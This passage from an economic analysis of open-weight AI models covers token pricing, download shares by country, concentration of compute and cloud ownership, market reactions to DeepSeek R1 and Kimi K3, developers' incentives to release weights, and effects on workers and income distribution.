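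Some evidence suggests that open models are reaching the public through other companies' apps. In July, DeepSeek more than tripled its share of the tokens used by personal assistants on Vercel, with most of the gain coming from Google's share. Many users of those assistants presumably don't know which model they are using.

Lower prices should also increase AI use, but perhaps not by much at first. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts the price of an open model by 10%, it sells about 11% more tokens. Some of those sales come from rival hosts, and OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to the cheaper host, so total use rises by less. Demirer and colleagues think the effect could be larger over several years, as companies find new uses for cheap AI. That seems likely to fit the growth in 2026, though cheaper models and better ones arrived together, so their effects are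 hard to separate.

### How far behind are open models?

By summer 2026, the best open model was close to the best closed one on general tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report. It was the smallest gap on record. Closed developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap may well have widened again.

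Four points may also be a bigger difference than it sounds. Demirer and colleagues warn that the points on this index aren't equal steps, so going from 60 to 61 could be a much bigger improvement than going from 20 to 21. Customers act as if the best closed models are worth more. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel, at 4.4 times the average price of other companies' tokens. Vercel points out that its customers can switch models by changing one line of code, which makes it hard to argue that they are trapped, although they would still need to test the new model on their own work, and that takes much longer.

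For a lot of work the gap hardly matters. On OpenRouter in late 2025, people who wanted translations mostly chose models well below the frontier and paid about $0.17 per million input tokens, while programmers chose much more capable models. A translation company loses very little by using a model that is four months behind, but a company whose agents rewrite its payment software might lose a great deal.

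### Who makes the models people download

Price data don't cover people who run models on their own computers. For them, the best evidence is downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download of each model per user per day. For recent trends, it included only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

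In the last year of the data, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for 14%. Individuals with no listed organisation accounted for about a third, and international or online groups for nearly a quarter. Companies' share fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025.

The power to adapt models has spread widely, with thousands of people changing them and sharing the results. But three of the most popular groups, which together account for over 22% of recent downloads, mainly repackage other developers' models, often by compressing them to run on smaller machines. Downloads of a compressed Qwen model count towards the group that compressed it, so the figures probably understate how much people rely on the original developers. Downloads also became more concentrated again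 in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen quickly became popular.

The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, about one two-thousandth as many as Muse Spark Open. A model that small can run on an ordinary laptop and do useful jobs such as sorting documents, but it is far less capable than a frontier assistant. Longpre and colleagues see a growing divide between the few users with machines that can run very large models and everyone else.

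The national figures are based on where developers are located, not where users live. India's 3.4% reflects downloads of models from Indian developers, so it doesn't measure how many Indians use open models or how much they benefit from them. Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used afterward. A hospital that downloads a model once might use it for 10,000 patients, or try it for an afternoon and delete it.

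### Where the savings go

Nagle and Yue call the buyers in their data "consumers", but note that many are companies. Their estimates also exclude fine-tuned models, which may be the most valuable use of open weights for a hospital or a broadcaster in a language with few speakers. A model these users can adapt may do a job that no closed model does, whereas a cheap general model saves them some money.

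The price studies measure savings only for the company that pays for the tokens. Suppose the company in the invented example runs a tutoring app and saves its $2,500 a month. It could lower the subscription price, pay its staff more or keep the money as profit. If parents can easily switch to another app that has made the same saving, the price will probably fall. If the company has a long contract with a school district, it has little reason to share the saving until the contract ends. Its workers can claim a share only if they can bargain for it, and cheaper AI might weaken their position by making them less expensive to replace.

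In poorer countries, the sixfold discount on tokens may decide whether a local company can afford to offer a service at all, which is a bigger benefit than a slightly cheaper subscription in a rich country. But someone also has to pay for phones, data and the work of adapting the service to the local language. The discount is also well short of the 20- to 100-fold fall that LeCun thought his smart glasses for Indian farmers would need.

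## Do the gains still go to those who own the compute?

A company that saves $2,500 a month by switching to an open model still pays its host $500, most of which pays for chips, data centres and electricity. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West focused on this kind of dependence on compute owners in their November 2024 Nature paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

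They accept that openness is useful because outsiders can inspect an open model, reuse it and build on it, which covers adaptation and part of control. But they argue that openness alone leaves power as concentrated as before, because a few large companies hold most of the other things a competitor needs.

- Data: developers rarely publish what they trained on, and big companies own many of the best collections.
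- Labour: many people, often badly paid, label data and rate models' answers.
- Software frameworks: most developers build models with PyTorch, which came from Meta, or TensorFlow, which came from Google. Both are free, but they mean that outside research and newly trained engineers fit those companies' systems.
- Compute: the paper puts Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at 70–90%.
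- Customers: a start-up with a good model usually has to reach people through a larger company's cloud or apps.

The French start-up Mistral became known for its open-weight models, but in early 2024 it made a deal with Microsoft, which invested in it and sold its models through the Azure cloud. Large companies had benefited from open software in similar ways before. IBM backed Linux, which helped it compete with Microsoft, and Google gave away Android and earned money from the services that came with it.

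This is a convincing account of why open weights don't create many rivals to Google. It matters less to a clinic that wants Qwen to summarise letters, because the clinic doesn't need data labellers and isn't competing with Google.

### Who owns the machines now

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

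Nvidia still dominates chips in most of the world. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training to inference, the only kind of compute most users of open weights need. China is an exception. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips there and Huawei had 28%, according to *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026). American export controls helped Huawei, so China isn't a typical market. Nvidia also faces competition from its own customers, including Google. According to Epoch AI, Google holds more AI compute than any other company, mostly on chips it designed itself, so the competition that weakens Nvidia also strengthens the largest owner of compute.

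Cloud figures are similar, though they cover much more than AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives 67% for the second quarter of 2026, but CRN's totals run higher than Synergy's own, so the share may not have risen. The three do compete with each other. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon lost three. The whole market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter in three years.

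### When one layer becomes free

Free models can help compute owners, because everyone who uses a model needs machines to run it. If more people use models because they are free, demand for those machines rises. The owners can then raise their prices, unless someone builds more machines.

To see how much, take the company that was choosing between a $500 open model and a $3,000 closed one. For simplicity, suppose the whole $500 pays for compute, and the closed developer also spends $500 on compute for every billion tokens.

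| Monthly use | Customer pays | Compute owners receive | Developer has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 1 billion tokens | $3,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Open model, 1 billion tokens | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Open model, 8 billion tokens | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

The closed developer loses its $2,500 margin, which also had to cover training. Compute owners gain nothing from the switch itself, since the number of tokens is the same. But if the company responds to the lower price by using eight times as much AI, compute owners' revenue from it rises eightfold.

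An eightfold increase is probably too high. If customers kept responding to price cuts at the rate Demirer and colleagues estimated, a cut this large would lead to six or seven times as much use, and some of the increase would come from rival hosts.

Compute owners' profits rise by less than their takings, because they have to buy and power eight times as many machines. If they keep a fifth of their takings, their profit rises by $700 a month, from $100 to $800. If they keep half, it rises by $1,750. The customer is better off by at least $2,500, because it saves that much on the first billion tokens and wouldn't buy the other seven billion unless they were worth the price. So the customer can get most of the benefit even when most of the money goes to compute owners.

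How much customers save depends on compute owners competing with one another. Competition between hosts isn't enough, because hosts that rent their machines have to pass on whatever the owners charge. If chips were so scarce that the price of a billion tokens rose from $500 to $1,500, the customer's saving would shrink from $2,500 to $1,500, and the compute owners would keep the other $1,000 as profit.

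Keeping models closed wouldn't solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, so compute owners get their $500 either way. They may get some of the $2,500 too, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Google owns part of Anthropic and Amazon has invested in both. Cloud companies also have many other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

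### How investors reacted

Share prices give a rough idea of who investors expect to gain. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares prices around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, chose a few days around each market reaction and measured the price changes.

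| Change in price | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Around K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek said it had been cheap to train. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and used many tokens per task, so it wasn't evidence that AI had become much cheaper to run. It was mainly bad news for companies selling similar models. Z.ai and MiniMax depend on their models. Alibaba has a cloud business and millions of shoppers in addition to its Qwen models, and it lost only 0.7%. Taboga concludes that open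 models move profits around the industry without eliminating them, and that companies with only a model to sell are the most exposed.

The pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. There are only two events, and Taboga doesn't try to separate their effects from those of other news, which in July 2026 included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Z.ai and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Alphabet also fits the conclusion poorly, because it owns more AI compute than anyone, yet its shares fell further in July 2026 than Nvidia's or the thinly traded futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic.

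Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so investors who expected R1 to reduce demand for chips have been wrong so far. Moonshot ran short of machines within days of releasing K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers.

Closed developers haven't lost their margins, contrary to the invented example. On OpenRouter, use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, though their share of tokens fell from 64% to 23%. Taboga attributes this to customers buying a whole service, including search, coding tools, reliable capacity and a company they can sue. Some customers still leave when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

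### What developers get in return

A company that gives away its model's weights must expect something in return. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate that return using 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. They scored how open each model was and counted how many developers built on it each month between July 2023 and October 2025.

They found that the immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost of openness, which includes the help it gives to competitors. They infer that developers expect to recover the rest later. People who adapt a model produce data, bug reports and new techniques, which its owner can use to improve the next one. If that is right, the thousands of people who fine-tune Qwen are doing some of Alibaba's research for free, and a developer doesn't have to release the improved model openly. Meta, for example,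 kept its strongest 2026 models closed.

Jamison and Yu assume that developers choose the level of openness that maximises profit, and calculate how large the later reward must be to justify that choice. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it can't show that developers ever receive the reward.

A common reply to the critics is that people can avoid compute owners by running small models at home. This is a real option for simple work, and someone who runs Muse Glimmer on a personal computer pays for the machine once and then only for electricity. But it is a poor option for anyone who needs a frontier model. Jamison and Yu found that openness attracted fewer extra developers as models became more capable, and for the strongest models in their data, more openness went with slightly less use. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that this is because stronger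 models need machines most people don't have, so users go back to the cloud.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a mathematical model to study how developers choose prices and openness together. A developer sells its AI model to a company that adapts it for the public. Later a rival arrives. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. Experience with the first model does the opposite, because it makes staying cheaper. The developer has three possible strategies:

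1. Harvest: open everything, charge a high fee and let the customer leave when the rival arrives. This pays when experience matters little.
2. Defend: keep the high fee but hold back some information, so that switching is harder.
3. Dominate: charge a low fee and open more, though not everything, so that the customer builds up enough experience to stay. This pays when experience matters a lot.

Xu and colleagues find that forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire. A developer that was using a low fee to keep its customer can no longer do so, and may raise the fee to earn what it can before the customer leaves. The customer then adapts the model less at first. They call this an openness trap if the early loss is bigger than the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another model.

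Subsidies can also backfire. Suppose a government pays $2 towards each use of a model that costs $10. The developer might raise its fee to $13 and become less open, so the customer would pay $11 for a model that is harder to adapt. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits the customer, the public and both developers. A government that wants to subsidize AI use should therefore check how prices change.

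These results apply best to models that are only partly open, or that customers use through the developer's own service. A developer can't charge a high fee for Apache-licensed weights when a dozen hosts offer the same model. The analysis also doesn't include compute owners, who could raise their prices in response to a subsidy if chips were scarce.

### Free access and an auction

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg says that auctioning compute to people who want more than the free version of his AI agent provides will give everyone the lowest possible price and will direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

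*No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) objects that auctions follow purchasing power and ignore need. Suppose Meta has one hour of compute left to sell. A trading firm expects to make $120 from it and bids $100. A nurse who wants to fight an unfair eviction needs it far more but can spare only $5, so the firm wins.

Daly adds in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that the rich will get more compute if it is scarce enough to auction, and that there will be nothing to auction if it is abundant. This slightly oversimplifies, because compute can be scarce at noon and plentiful at three in the morning, when an auction would let the nurse buy it cheaply. Selling to the trading firm could also help pay for the free service. But Meta would run the auction, decide how much compute to offer and receive the money, so people would have to trust it not to restrict supply.

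Giving everyone the same amount of compute wouldn't give them the same power as Meta. Brandtzaeg points out that the companies that own the infrastructure would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. According to a round-up of responses by Shimabukuro, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, calls the plan "home ownership in a company town". He distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. Two people with equally good AI lawyers would be evenly matched in a dispute with each other, but in a dispute with Meta, both would depend on the company to keep their lawyer running.

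Open weights are a partial answer, because people who dislike Meta's terms can run an open model on machines rented from someone else.

### People who own no capital

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) describes two ways AI can increase inequality: innovators can earn far more than their costs, and machines can change what people's work is worth. Open weights help with the first by reducing the developer's $2,500 margin, but they don't solve the second and could make it worse.

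Suppose the billion tokens a month can do the work of a clerk who earns $2,800. The company has no reason to replace her while AI costs $3,000, but it does when AI costs $500. Even if she keeps her job, she is then in a poor position to ask for a raise. She gains if the things she buys get cheaper, but that may not make up for losing her wages.

Zuckerberg argues that compute will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than to automate existing jobs. The economist Pascual Restrepo examines a version of this idea in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which imagines a future where compute can do all economically valuable work. In this future, some people still have jobs, as Zuckerberg predicts, but their wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace them. As compute grows, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Wages could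 still be high if compute were very valuable in other uses, but almost all the growth in income would go to people who own compute.

AI can't yet do all work, and older technologies have created jobs as well as destroying them. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that workers have gained when new kinds of work appeared quickly enough to replace the work that machines took over. So far AI's effects look modest. Daly cites a 2026 review by the International Labour Organization, which found that AI had displaced few workers and that the time people said it saved them hadn't measurably raised their earnings.

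Some income from compute reaches people who live near data centres, such as the teachers in Richland Parish who got bonuses. But Daly reports that Meta received a tax exemption there worth an estimated $3.3 billion, and that a consultant to the state's regulators expected the project's power needs to add $8 to $13 a month to household bills.

People can also buy shares in Nvidia or Google, and many do so through their pensions. But the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, according to the Federal Reserve. A free AI agent doesn't change that, because it gives its users no claim on the profits of the company that runs it.

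The clerk might use the $500 model to start a bookkeeping business, which she couldn't have afforded at $3,000. This is the best argument that open weights spread income, and some people will do well this way. But other former clerks can rent the same model at the same price, and so can her customers. Competition will push down what she can charge for anything the model does on its own. She will earn a good living only if she offers something else that's hard to copy, such as local knowledge or clients who trust her.
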